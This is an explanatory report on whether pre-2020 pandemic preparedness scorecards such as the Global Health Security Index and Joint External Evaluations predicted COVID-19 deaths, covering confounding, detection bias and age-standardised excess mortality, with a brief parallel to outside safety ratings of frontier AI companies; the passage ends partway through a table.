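# Do preparedness scorecards predict performance in a crisis? Pandemic rankings and AI company safety ratings

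## How preparedness was scored before 2020, and what it means for a score to predict

A preparedness scorecard rates how ready a country or an organisation is for a crisis that has not yet come. Several cover epidemics, and by the end of 2019 nearly every country had at least one score for its ability to prevent, detect and contain an outbreak. Within a few months COVID-19 had reached most of those countries, which gave researchers a rare chance to test whether scores given before a crisis held any information about how countries would fare in it. The answer matters outside public health too, because banks, factories and lately AI companies also receive safety grades from people who have not yet seen them in serious trouble.

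### Capacity, performance and outcome

Scorecards mostly measure capacity, meaning the laws, plans, staff, laboratories and procedures a country has in place. Performance is what the country does during a crisis, such as how many days the health ministry takes to order mass testing, or whether stockpiled masks leave the warehouse. The outcome is the result, measured in deaths or damage.

Each step can fail independently. A country can have an excellent stockpile and a plan for using it, but a head of government who ignores the plan. Another can react quickly and well and still have many deaths, because its population is old or because the virus arrived weeks before anybody knew to look for it. So a scorecard can measure capacity accurately and still predict deaths poorly. When a country with a high score has a bad outcome, the raters may have misjudged its capacity, or they may have judged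 it correctly and something else caused the outcome. Better scorecard questions would fix the first problem but might not help with the second.

### What it means for a score to predict

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score from before an event matches a result from after it. The usual first measure is the correlation, written r, which shows how closely two quantities move together on a scale from -1 to 1. At 1 they rise in step, at -1 one falls steadily as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relationship. The square of r is the share of variation the two have in common, so at an r of 0.5 they share only a quarter of their variation.

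In an invented example, three poor countries and three rich ones each have a preparedness score from 0 to 100 and a death toll from the epidemic that followed.

| Country | Wealth | Score | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | poor | 30 | 210 |
| B | poor | 40 | 180 |
| C | poor | 50 | 210 |
| D | rich | 60 | 110 |
| E | rich | 70 | 80 |
| F | rich | 80 | 110 |

Across all six countries the correlation is strong (r is -0.85 and its square is 0.71), but within each group, poor or rich, r is 0. Among the poor countries, C scored 20 points more than A and lost exactly as many people. Wealth raised the scores and separately lowered the deaths, so the score added nothing to what anyone could have guessed from wealth. Statisticians call wealth a confounder here, meaning a third quantity that affects both the score and the result, and so creates a link between them or hides one.

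Age differences between countries can just as easily hide a link. Suppose the disease kills mainly old people, and the rich countries, D, E and F, have more of them and each lose another 150 people per 100,000. Their death rates rise to 260, 230 and 260, and r across the six countries becomes +0.76. The best-prepared countries now appear to have done worst, although no country's preparedness has changed. Researchers adjust for such differences by comparing countries of similar wealth or age, or by fitting a regression, a statistical model that estimates the separate contributions of several quantities at once. Reasonable people disagree about what to adjust for.

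Whether confounding matters also depends on what the score is used for. An insurer who only needs to predict where more people will die could have relied on the scores in the table, since the countries with high scores did lose fewer people. But a donor who paid to raise country A's score from 30 to 50 would have prevented no deaths.

### Scores that countries give themselves

Epidemic preparedness scoring grew out of a treaty. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the International Health Regulations. The 2005 version mainly requires them to report potential international health emergencies rapidly, and to build and maintain core public health systems to find, stop and prevent disease. All 194 WHO members agreed to this. But progress from 2007 to 2014 was slow, according to *Preparedness for global health threats*, an explainer by the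 public health organisation Resolve to Save Lives.

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 infected more than 28,000 people and killed at least 10,000. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone could neither detect it quickly nor respond to it on their own. *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) describes how delays in the world's response led to calls for open measurement of what each country could do.

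The treaty already required countries to report on themselves, and since 2018 they have done so each year through a form called the States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Report (SPAR). A government rates itself at one of five levels on each item. Each level is converted to a percentage of the top level, and the percentages under a heading are averaged. *A Review and Future Directions for Global Public Health Security Assessment Tools* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) gives the example of a country that rates itself at level 3 on the first item under a heading and level 4 on the second. Those levels convert to 60% and 80%, which average 70%.

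A country at level 5 on one item and level 2 on the other also gets 70%. The average doesn't distinguish a country with middling scores throughout from one that is very strong on half the items and weak on the rest, though the weak items may determine how the country fares in an outbreak. Equal weighting also assumes that every item contributes equally to readiness, which Cheng and colleagues doubt.

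The larger worry is that governments fill in the form themselves. Cheng and colleagues found no robust checking of the answers and good reasons for governments to skew them. A government may rate itself high to protect its reputation or to secure development money. Some governments instead rate themselves lower when they face an outside evaluation. Some also submit the form late, with little consequence.

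### Scores that visitors check

The Joint External Evaluation (JEE), which the WHO launched in 2016, adds an outside review to the self-assessment. It covers 19 areas, again on a five-level scale. Domestic experts score the country first. A team of foreign experts from the WHO and elsewhere then reviews their scores, spends about a week in the country and makes its own ratings, and the WHO publishes the results. Resolve to Save Lives averages the 19 areas into a ReadyScore from 0 to 100 and classes countries that score 80 or more as "better prepared". In the spring of 2020, Canada and Singapore had ReadyScores of 93, New Zealand 89, the United States 87, Vietnam 57 and the Democratic Republic of Congo 35.

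A week-long visit is much more informative than a form. But evaluators differ in background and in how they interpret the items, and they start from the country's self-assessment. The evaluation is also voluntary. China, Italy, France, Germany, Russia and Brazil had no ReadyScore when the pandemic began because none of them had completed an evaluation. This seriously limits comparisons of scores with deaths, because they leave out several of the countries that the first waves hit hardest, and the countries that do invite evaluators may not be typical.

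### The 2019 Global Health Security Index

*Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* traces the next scorecard to these concerns about self-assessment, the skewed selection of countries, and the difficulty of comparing JEEs. The Global Health Security Index, or GHS Index, came out in October 2019. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security built it with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. The raters worked entirely from public material such as laws, plans, government websites, WHO data and news reports, so they could cover 195 countries without needing anyone's permission.

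About 110 researchers and reviewers spent more than 15,000 hours on 140 questions. To keep the researchers' opinions out of the score, most questions have a yes-or-no answer worth 1 or 0, such as whether the country has a law that requires a prescription for antibiotics. A few have more steps. For example, a country gets 3 points if it subjects staff who handle dangerous pathogens to drug tests, background checks and psychological checks, and 1 point if it requires only one of the three. Other questions take a figure from an existing database, such as the number of veterinarians per 100,000 people. The makers then rescaled the values to a range of 0 to 100 using the formula (x - min)/(max - min), where min and max are the lowest and highest values among the 195 countries. A value halfway between the two becomes 50. A score of 100 therefore means that a country has the highest value of the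 195, not that its conditions are perfect, and a score of 0 means that it has the lowest, not that it has nothing.

The answers feed into six categories, and the overall score is a weighted sum of the six. A panel of outside experts set the weights.

| Category | Weight | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3% | 83.1 | 68.3 |
| Detection and reporting | 19.2% | 98.2 | 87.3 |
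| Rapid response | 19.2% | 79.7 | 91.9 |
| Health system | 16.7% | 73.8 | 59.8 |
| Compliance with international norms | 15.8% | 85.3 | 81.2 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Overall score | | 83.5 | 77.9 |

The United States had the highest score in the world at 83.5, the sum of its weighted parts of 13.5, 18.9, 15.3, 12.3, 13.5 and 10.0. The United Kingdom came second, followed by the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, which each scored between 75 and 76. The average score was 40.2.

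Equal weights would have given each of the six categories 16.7%. The experts gave more to detection and rapid response, kept the health system at that share, and gave less to the risk environment, which covers background conditions such as government effectiveness, public confidence in government, poverty and infrastructure. Later editions dropped the expert weights. Their importance is easy to overstate, because with equal weights the United States would still have come first, with a score of about 83, and the United Kingdom second, with about 77.

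Reliance on public documents had larger effects. One question was whether a country's national laboratories could run at least five of ten core diagnostic tests. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that some countries got a "no" even though they very likely could, because they had not published that information. The makers sent their findings to all 195 governments for correction and heard back from 16, which did not include the United States or the United Kingdom.

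The makers themselves calculated the clearest sign of the problem, a correlation of 0.78 between the overall score and a United Nations rating of how well governments provide services and information online. This means the two have about 61% of their variation in common. The makers' explanation was that researchers can find more evidence about a government that puts more online. The score's correlation with national income per person was only 0.44, or about 19% in common, which Cameron and colleagues took as a sign that wealth alone may not determine health security.

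A country's preparedness score can depend heavily on the method. The index and the ReadyScore agree well across countries, with a correlation of 0.82, but some countries score much lower on the index. Singapore has 93 on the ReadyScore and 58.7 on the index, Japan 92 and 59.8, New Zealand 89 and 54.0, and the United Arab Emirates 91 and 46.7. The United States scores about the same on both. Part of the difference comes from the wider range of subjects in the index, and part probably comes from what the raters could find without visiting, but the totals don't show which part is larger.

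Cameron and colleagues give two examples of information that never appears in public documents: how active a country's interministerial working groups are, and how long the country usually takes to start responding after it detects an emergency. Both are close to performance as defined here. The makers tried to measure it by asking whether a country's emergency operations centre had been activated within 120 minutes, in an exercise or a real event, during the past year, but few countries publish that information.

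### Was the index meant as a forecast?

The makers presented the index mainly as a way to improve preparedness. In their "theory of change", Cameron and colleagues explain that public scores would show governments their own gaps and their neighbours', help donors decide where to send money, and create the political will to spend it. They hoped that over time the index would "spur measurable changes in national health security", with the 2019 scores as a baseline for tracking progress. Their main finding was that no country, including the top-ranked one, was fully prepared.

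They also stated, as one of their principles, that an untested capacity is not enough. They reported that 85% of countries showed no evidence of having completed a WHO simulation exercise on a biological threat in the previous year, and that fewer than 5% showed a requirement to test their emergency operations centre annually.

Several claims in the same report make little sense unless the score has some connection with what happens in an outbreak, even though the report doesn't forecast which countries would lose the fewest people. Cameron and colleagues wrote that countries should know their neighbours' preparedness "to gauge the likelihood that an outbreak could spread". They also wrote that building and paying for the capabilities in the index would "save lives". Their map of results labelled countries "most prepared", "more prepared" or "least prepared", which most readers will take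 as a guess about which countries would cope.

Once the pandemic began, other researchers treated the scores as predictions. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* started from the hypothesis that countries with higher scores on either scorecard would detect their first COVID-19 case sooner and suffer fewer deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* treats the index as a numerical form of the common expectation that prosperous, well-organised countries with advanced medicine would suffer less harm from a new virus.

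The makers now reject this reading. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Methodology* (2026), which accompanies a later edition for African countries, they ask users to treat the framework as an assessment of existing capacities and "not as a predictive measure". They point out that political decisions, the type of disease, how it spreads and chance all affect the actual damage.

The 2019 index, like a fire inspection, was not a forecast, and nobody should expect it to have predicted exact death counts. But if buildings with good inspection grades burned as often and as badly as those with poor ones, their owners would have reason to doubt the grades. A fair test of the index is whether, among countries with similar wealth, populations and luck, those with higher scores tended to do better.

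### A first check, against older diseases

When COVID-19 arrived, there was almost no evidence on that question for the GHS Index, which was a few months old. Boyd, Wilson and Nelson (2020) made the first serious attempt to supply some in *Validation analysis of Global Health Security Index (GHSI) scores 2019*. They used 2017 estimates of the causes of death in each country from the international Global Burden of Disease study. Their main outcome was the share of all deaths due to communicable disease, a category that in these data also includes deaths in childbirth, newborn deaths and deaths from malnutrition.

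After adjustment for national income per person and population size, countries scoring 10 points higher on the index had, on average, a 4.8% lower share of deaths from these causes. The figure presumably means percentage points, since the model fitted a straight line to percentages. If one country had 30% of its deaths from these causes, a similar country scoring 10 points higher would be expected to have about 25%. The model explained 28% of the variation between countries.

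Boyd and colleagues also checked whether countries expected to be better prepared had higher scores. Countries with at least one SARS case in 2003 might have learned from it, and they scored 8.2 points higher than countries of similar income without one. Those with more than one case scored 13.8 points higher. Countries that had received American aid for health security between 2014 and 2019 scored 6 points higher than comparable countries. Past Ebola outbreaks made no clear difference, though only 13 countries had had one. These comparisons give some support to the index as a measure of preparedness, but they don't test whether countries with higher scores handle outbreaks better.

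So higher scores went with fewer deaths. This was still weak evidence about a new pandemic, first because the deaths were from 2017 and the researchers gathered most of the scores in 2018 and 2019. Comparing a score with results that already exist tests what statisticians call concurrent validity. It can show that an index and an outcome are correlated, but not that the index would have predicted the outcome.

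The diseases were also a poor test of pandemic preparedness. When Boyd and colleagues narrowed the outcome to five causes, they used diarrhoeal disease, HIV, lower respiratory infections, meningitis and tuberculosis. Countries keep such deaths down over decades, through clean water, vaccination and ordinary clinics. A new respiratory virus leaves governments weeks to act, with no vaccine and no established treatment. The share of deaths from infections also falls where people live long enough to die of heart disease or cancer, whatever the government has done about epidemics.

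Confounding is a deeper problem, as the results by category show. Boyd and colleagues used rank correlations, which compare the order of countries instead of the raw figures. The overall score had a correlation of -0.56 with the share of deaths from communicable disease. The correlation was -0.71 for the risk environment, -0.37 for rapid response, which one would expect to matter most in an emergency, and only -0.24 for compliance with international norms. The risk environment also has a rank correlation of 0.91 with national income per person, so the category most strongly linked to deaths put countries in nearly the same order as income does.

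The main model adjusted for income to address this problem, and the 4.8% figure remained after the adjustment. But Boyd and colleagues also ran a model with five background measures: income, population, health spending, education and political stability. In that model, only education and political stability had a statistically significant association with deaths. If the model also included the index score, as the wording suggests, the score's own association with deaths was not statistically significant. Education and stable government may both lower deaths and raise scores, as wealth did in the invented example. They may also be part of what makes a country prepared, in which case adjusting for them removes some of the preparedness being tested. Data of this kind cannot distinguish between these explanations.

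Boyd and colleagues called the index only a "somewhat valid" measure of health security and wrote that its predictive validity "remains to be explored". Critics were already pointing out that the United States and the United Kingdom had high scores and many deaths, but Boyd and colleagues thought it premature to dwell on that in the middle of a pandemic. Countries with low scores might be missing many of their cases, and countries that had done well so far might yet be overwhelmed. Boyd and colleagues asked for scores to be compared with excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times) once the pandemic was over, or after two years at the earliest, but most researchers did not wait that long.

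### Why the question now arises for AI

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is its published rules for which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. An audit is an outside examination of whether the company follows those rules. Since 2024 outside groups have graded these companies on safety, based largely on what the companies publish about themselves, much as the GHS Index graded governments. A framework is capacity in the sense used above, and performance is what the company does when a model crosses a threshold and there is a launch date to meet.

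## The first comparisons with COVID-19 results, 2020 to 2022

Politicians cited the 2019 ranking before any researcher had tested it. On 26 February 2020, when officials had detected 15 cases inside the United States, President Donald Trump read out the GHS Index's top ten countries at a press conference on the new virus. "We're rated number one for being prepared," he said, according to the White House (2020) transcript. A reporter pointed out that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, thought the virus would inevitably spread in the country. Trump replied that the United States was "totally prepared" and added, "You see that from the study."

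At the same event Anne Schuchat of the CDC advised hospitals, businesses and schools to dust off their pandemic plans and make sure they were ready. Her advice was closer to the main finding of the 2019 report, that no country was fully prepared. But on 5 March a member of South Africa's National Assembly told colleagues that the country's 34th place in the ranking "gives confidence" in the health department. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman, 2021) cites the speech as an example of how politicians read such lists.

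By late 2021 more than 700,000 Americans had died of COVID-19, the highest toll of any country. The United Kingdom, second in the index, had about seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had said would be a "good outcome", according to the IMF's *Metrics upended* (2021). These totals are poor evidence against the index, although they made it look absurd and are still often cited in discussions of it. The United States has a very large population, and in May 2020 its death rate per million was about a third of Belgium's. Two countries are also too few to show whether high scores generally went with bad results.

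### Rich countries in the first wave

In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) compared 36 of the 37 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, using figures from 15 May 2020. They ranked each country on recorded cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of cases that had recovered. They averaged each country's four ranks and compared the result with its place in the index.

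The rank correlation was -0.41, so countries ranked higher in the index tended to do worse. The United States, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, all in the top 15 of the index, took the bottom five places. New Zealand, 35th in the index, came first. But Australia, fourth in the index, came second, and South Korea, ninth, came third.

The recovery figures are unreliable. They put New Zealand's recovery rate at 124% and those of the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Norway below 1%, presumably because some governments weren't counting recoveries. This distorted some of the results. Norway had fewer cases and deaths per million than Denmark but finished 17 places below it, and without the recovery ranks the two would have tied. The overall finding doesn't depend on these figures, however. The published ranks for deaths per million alone have a correlation of about -0.40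 with the index.

Aitken and colleagues had reached a similar result earlier in 2020. Their paper's title calls the index "predictive of Covid-19 burden, but in the opposite direction".

Kaiser and colleagues ranked 178 countries by index score and by deaths per million as of 16 June 2020. They looked most closely at the 29 countries with the highest household incomes, where a lack of money was least likely to explain the results. The United Kingdom ranked 2nd in the index and 176th by deaths, a gap of 174 places, and the gap for the United States was 170. Only 20 countries had a death rank within 20 places of their index rank, while nearly 40 would be expected to if the two rankings were unrelated.

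This method is harsh on rich countries. All 29 ranked lower on COVID-19 results than on the index. Even New Zealand, with 4 deaths per million, fell 26 places because about 60 countries had reported fewer deaths per million. Some of those countries had probably handled the virus well, but others had barely been exposed to it yet or weren't recording deaths from it.

Kaiser and colleagues doubted that a better-built index would help a government in the middle of a crisis, and they preferred the simple rule of acting early. They used a tracker of government measures in more than 120 countries to calculate how many days before or after a country's third COVID-19 death each measure began. Japan and South Korea had acted to increase mask supply and started public information campaigns at least 14 days before their third death. The countries with the most deaths per million waited longer to take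 similar steps.

This advice is sensible, and it concerns performance, whereas the index mostly measured capacity. But it can't be fairly compared with the index. Kaiser and colleagues drew the rule from results they had already seen, in a selection of countries that left out several with fragmented regional responses, and they did not measure how well governments enforced their policies. Nobody could have used the rule to score countries in 2019, because it describes what governments did after the virus arrived.

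### Age, flights and the date of the count

Rich countries have older populations, and the virus reached many of them early. An analysis published in June 2020 by Think Global Health, an online magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations, tried to allow for both. It adjusted recorded deaths for each country's age structure and counted them over the 50 days after the country's first death, to compare countries at the same stage of the epidemic. Higher scores on the JEE and the GHS Index still seemed to go with higher death rates. Scores in the index's rapid response category showed the same disappointing pattern as its overall scores. Vietnam, 50th in the index and 59th on the JEE, was among the countries that had contained the virus best.

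*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* tested the scores against detection time as well as deaths. It measured detection time as the number of days from 31 December 2019 until a country confirmed its first case. It included the 26 countries that had done so by 20 February 2020, when known first cases outside China still came from travel to China. The median was 26 days for countries that the index classed as "most prepared", 30 for the "more prepared" and 27 for the "least prepared", though the last group had only two countries.

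The estimated number of infected air passengers a country received predicted its detection time better than its preparedness score did. The researchers estimated how many such passengers each country was likely to have received from four Chinese cities in January. With Nepal excluded, this risk alone explained about 63% of the variation in detection time, and adding the index score improved the prediction very little. The figure drops to 33% when Nepal is included, because it probably received few infected passengers but found a case after 25 days. The test is also limited because a country can't detect a virus that hasn't arrived, and nobody knew when the first infected traveller had landed in each place.

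Up to 1 July 2020, countries with higher scores on either scorecard tended to have more, not fewer, deaths per million, though the correlations were weak (0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the JEE). After the researchers adjusted for age and other differences between countries, neither score had a statistically significant link with deaths in either direction. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

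Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, followed 91 countries for longer. They adjusted for age, wealth, health spending, access to care, democracy, government restrictions, tourist arrivals and testing. They then compared JEE scores with the logarithm of total COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people at three dates:

| Time into the pandemic | Change in log deaths per point of JEE score | p-value |
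|---|---|---|
| 3 months | +0.05 | 0.02 |
| 6 months | +0.02 | 0.27 |
| 12 months | -0.03 | 0.19 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if none existed, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, each additional point on the JEE was associated with about 5% more deaths at three months and about 3% fewer at twelve, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. The countries and the scorecard were the same throughout, so a researcher who published after three months would have reported a significant link in the wrong direction, while one who waited a year would have found no significant link.

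Jain and colleagues ran the same kind of model on deaths from ordinary communicable diseases before the pandemic. The change per point was also -0.03, but with a p-value of 0.003. They suggest that the JEE may suit small outbreaks of known diseases better than pandemics of unknown ones. That may be right, but the two estimates are the same size and differ mainly in their uncertainty.

Their results also show why such links may not be causal. Stricter government restrictions were associated with more COVID-19 deaths at three and six months, most likely because governments imposed stricter rules where more people were dying.

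The change over time was much larger in Europe. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied 20 European countries, chosen because they were close together and had roughly comparable populations and fairly reliable data. In mid-2020 the correlation between index scores and recorded COVID-19 deaths per person was +0.52, so higher-scoring countries had again tended to record more deaths. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation. It was -0.55 in July 2021 and -0.71 at the end of that year, by which time higher-scoring countries had clearly tended to record fewer deaths per person.

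Much of the reversal came from central and eastern Europe. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates of the 20 in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. All four had index scores below 55, so their early results had seemed to show that a country could do well with a modest score.

Goldschmidt concluded that the early researchers had judged too quickly, and his figures for these 20 countries support that conclusion. In July 2021 the index's correlation with excess mortality was -0.69. But the correlation for national income per person was -0.71, so ranking the countries by their 2019 income would have predicted their excess deaths about as well as the index did.

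### What the makers found in their own index

In 2021 the index's makers published their own analysis, *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, by Rose, Paterra and colleagues. It compared excess deaths per 100,000 people 100, 300, 400 and 500 days after each country's first detected case, and covered 112 to 128 countries, depending on the date. Excess deaths were a better measure than recorded COVID-19 deaths, which depend on how many people a country tests.

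The analysis focused on the index's individual indicators more than on whether the overall score predicted deaths. It started with all the indicators and repeatedly dropped the two with the weakest links to excess deaths, until about two thirds of those left were statistically significant. Twelve indicators remained. This procedure can suggest which parts of an index deserve another look, but it can't validate the index. It tests the indicators against the same deaths used to choose them, so some will pass by luck.

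Even with this advantage, higher scores on several of the twelve went with more excess deaths. One recorded whether a country had exercised its response plans, with possible scores of 0, 50 and 100. At 100 days, each point went with 0.32 more excess deaths per 100,000, so a country with full marks had about 32 more than an otherwise similar country with none. This result is awkward for the makers, who had insisted in 2019 that plans need testing. Rose and colleagues attribute it partly to the crude scale, on which 73% of countries scored zero. Higher scores for international health commitments and for political stability and security also went with more excess deaths. The researchers' explanation is that governments with these strengths also keep better records and so count more of their dead.

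They have some evidence for this. The 17 countries with no excess-death data at 500 days scored an average of 7.75 out of 100 for surveillance and reporting. But weak data could be used to explain almost any inconvenient result, and it could also have produced some of the convenient ones.

The factors most strongly linked to excess deaths were not part of the 2019 score. Island countries had about 121 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 at 500 days than comparable countries with land borders. Each additional point on a 100-point scale of how free of corruption people perceive a government to be was associated with 3.7 fewer excess deaths per 100,000. Countries with more cohesive societies also did better. Countries with earlier experience of SARS or MERS, two related coronavirus diseases, had fewer deaths for the first 300 days, but the difference was small by day 500. Rose and colleagues suggest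 that other countries had learned by then.

They defend the index by comparing it to a check on fire alarms, which can show that the alarms work but not whether people will leave the building when they ring. Their analysis still doesn't show that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths.

### The Lancet study of 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues published the largest study of the period, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, in the medical journal *The Lancet* in April 2022. Several of them had worked on the Think Global Health analysis two years earlier. The study covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers analyzed infections per person and deaths per infection separately, because a country can be good at stopping the virus from spreading but poor at treating the sick, or the reverse.

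Their figures were estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research institute at the University of Washington. The institute corrects reported deaths for undercounting, then estimates infections from deaths, hospital data, reported cases and antibody surveys. Where data are sparse, the estimates depend heavily on the model. For Afghanistan, the institute estimated 988 infections per 1,000 people, with an uncertainty interval from 507 to 1,111.

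In the first of the analysis's three stages, the researchers estimated what each country's figures would have been under world-average conditions. They adjusted infections for season, altitude, income per person, population density and likely past exposure to related coronaviruses, which they judged from the bat species living there. They adjusted deaths per infection for age, and then for income, density, the same bat measure, body weight, smoking, air pollution, lung disease and cancer.

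In the second stage they compared these adjusted figures with measures that a government can influence. Twelve were preparedness measures: the JEE, the GHS Index and their components. The others covered health care, quality of government, inequality and trust. They tested each measure separately and required a p-value below 0.0018, because 28 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce one or two false positives by chance.

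In the third stage, they looked at how trust and corruption might affect infections. They checked whether people in countries with more trust or less corruption had reduced their movement more, according to smartphone data, and were more likely to have been vaccinated.

None of the 12 preparedness measures had a meaningful link with infections or with deaths per infection. Hospital beds, health spending and access to health care did no better. Trust did have a link with infections:

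| Factor | Share of variation in infections | Share of variation in deaths per infection |
|---|---|---|
| Age structure | not included | 46.7% |
| Trust in other people | 16.5% | no significant link |
| Trust in government | 7.4% | no significant link |
| Altitude | 5.4% | not included |
| National income per person | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Season | 2.1% | not included |
| Unexplained | 60.6% | 44.4% |

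Countries with less corrupt governments also had fewer infections, though this link was smaller than the ones with trust. Trust in science, income inequality, democracy, populism and government effectiveness had no significant link with either outcome. Among the richer countries, where vaccines were available, more trust and less corruption went with higher vaccination rates. Less corruption also went with larger reductions in movement.

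Bollyky and colleagues used the trust results to estimate that the world might have had 12.9% fewer infections if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40.3% fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people. These reductions hold only if trust itself causes people to avoid infection, and the study can't show that it does.

Some of the trust surveys date from as late as 2021, so people may have trusted their governments and neighbours more because the pandemic had gone well. Low trust in other people is also closely correlated with inequality and corruption, and any of the three could be the cause of worse outcomes. The shares in the table were calculated as if the two kinds of trust were independent, which they probably aren't. Even so, the link between trust and outcomes appeared in the first ten months of the pandemic as well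 as over the whole period, and it held in nearly all of the researchers' checks.

The null result for preparedness also needs careful interpretation, because the strict threshold that guards against false positives makes a modest link easy to miss. The researchers also removed the effect of income from infections and deaths but not from the preparedness scores. This tends to shrink any link between scores and outcomes, because the scores still partly reflect differences in wealth that the outcomes no longer do. The adjustment could have hidden a weak link, though probably not a strong one.

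*Are we prepared for the next pandemic?*, a post on a research site run by the publisher Springer Nature, gives a common defence of the scorecards, that the capacities they measure are necessary but not sufficient for a good response. Bollyky and colleagues argue that a high score was not even necessary, and point to Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic, which had low scores but also low adjusted rates of infection and of deaths per infection. Three countries are weak evidence, particularly when one of them is Burundi, where a model fills many of the gaps in the records. The researchers add that the capacities could still be useful in the next pandemic.

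### The official verdicts

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank had convened, warned in September 2019 that countries were not ready for a new respiratory virus. In October 2020, before the Lancet study appeared, it declared that "current measures of preparedness are not predictive" (quoted in The Independent Panel's *Monitoring Pandemic Readiness*, 2025). The board wanted future measures to cover more than the health sector, for example by including social protection, meaning support for people who lose their income.

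The WHO's interim assessment of April 2021 found no correlation between JEE scores and COVID-19 results in the 100 countries that had completed an evaluation. In May 2021, the committee that oversees the WHO's emergency work also reported no evidence of a relationship. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO had set up to review the world's handling of the pandemic, published its main report the same month. Bollyky and colleagues cite that report for the finding that the countries experts had considered best prepared were not the most successful. In its 2025 paper, the Independent Panel says the GHS Index was rigorously prepared but was wrong about important high-income countries and rated some poorer ones too low.

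These studies could not determine how much of the higher reported deaths in high-scoring countries reflected greater actual losses, and how much reflected older populations and more complete counting. The latest death counts they used were from the end of 2021, before the pandemic was over. Because richer countries tend to score higher, it was also unclear whether a country's score helped predict its outcome once its national income was known.

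## The comparisons redone with corrected death counts, 2023 to 2026

A country that tests widely and registers nearly every death will report more COVID-19 deaths than a country that does neither, even if the same number of people die in both. This error is called detection bias. It is a particular problem for preparedness scorecards because they award points for laboratories, surveillance and open reporting. So high scores should be somewhat associated with higher recorded deaths, whatever effect preparedness has on the actual number.

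*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies that had appeared by mid-2024, 12 of which looked at mortality. Seven found higher mortality in countries with higher GHS Index scores, three found lower mortality and three found no clear link. One study is counted twice because its result changed over time. This tally counts against the index, but it gives a comparison of recorded deaths from the first wave as much weight as one that corrects two years of deaths for undercounting and age.

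### Two countries and three death counts

Two hypothetical countries, G and H, each have a million people. G has a high preparedness score, an old population and good records. H has a low score and a young population, and it records only a quarter of its pandemic deaths.

| | Country G | Country H |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness score | 70 | 30 |
| People aged 65 or over | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| People under 65 | 800,000 | 950,000 |
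| Recorded COVID-19 deaths | 1,800 | 390 |
| Excess deaths | 1,920 | 1,560 |

G recorded 180 deaths per 100,000 people, more than four times H's 39. Counting excess deaths instead removes most of the gap, but G still looks worse, at 192 per 100,000 against 156.

To allow for age as well, a researcher can borrow the death rates of a third country, called the reference country. The comparative mortality ratio (CMR) is a country's excess deaths divided by the number of people who would have died there at the reference country's rates:

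CMR = D / Σ(uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here D is the country's excess deaths, uᵢ is the reference country's death rate in age group i, and pᵢ is the number of people the country has in that age group. Suppose that in the reference country one in 100 people aged 65 or over died, and one in 2,000 younger people. At those rates G would have had 2,000 deaths among people aged 65 or over and 400 among younger people, or 2,400 in all, so its ratio is 1,920 / 2,400 = 0.8. H would have had 500 and 475, or 975 in all, so its ratio is 1,560 / 975 = 1.6. After adjusting for age, H did twice as badly as G, and the country with the higher score now has the better result.

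Statisticians call this indirect age standardisation. It requires only the age structure of each country's population, which is known nearly everywhere, not the ages of the people who died. But countries with young populations have few expected deaths to divide by, so an error in their excess deaths changes the ratio a lot. If H's excess deaths were 780 instead of 1,560, its ratio would be 0.8, the same as G's, and the comparison would show no link between score and ratio.

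### The index against corrected deaths in 183 countries

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, calculated this ratio for 183 countries, with the United States as the reference. They used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which also supplied data for the Lancet study.

Before age standardisation, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was +0.11, which could easily be chance. Afterwards it was -0.39. Both figures use excess deaths, so the age adjustment changed the correlation from positive to negative.

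A correlation of -0.39 is modest, with the score and the ratio sharing about 15% of their variation. If both followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true here, the higher-scoring country in a random pair would have the lower ratio about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The GHS Index website described the result in stronger terms, as a finding that the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacity had lower pandemic mortality than less prepared ones. The United States, still first in the index, had the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

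The choice of reference country matters little among the 22 with suitable data on deaths by age. Ledesma and colleagues recalculated the ratios using each of the other 21 in place of the United States, and the results correlated at 0.98 or higher with the originals. But all 22 are in Europe, North America or Northeast Asia. Some evidence suggests that deaths rise less steeply with age in poorer countries. If so, American rates would predict too few deaths in a young population and make its ratio too high.

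The six categories of the index differed a great deal:

| Category | Correlation with the mortality ratio |
|---|---|
| Risk environment | -0.59 |
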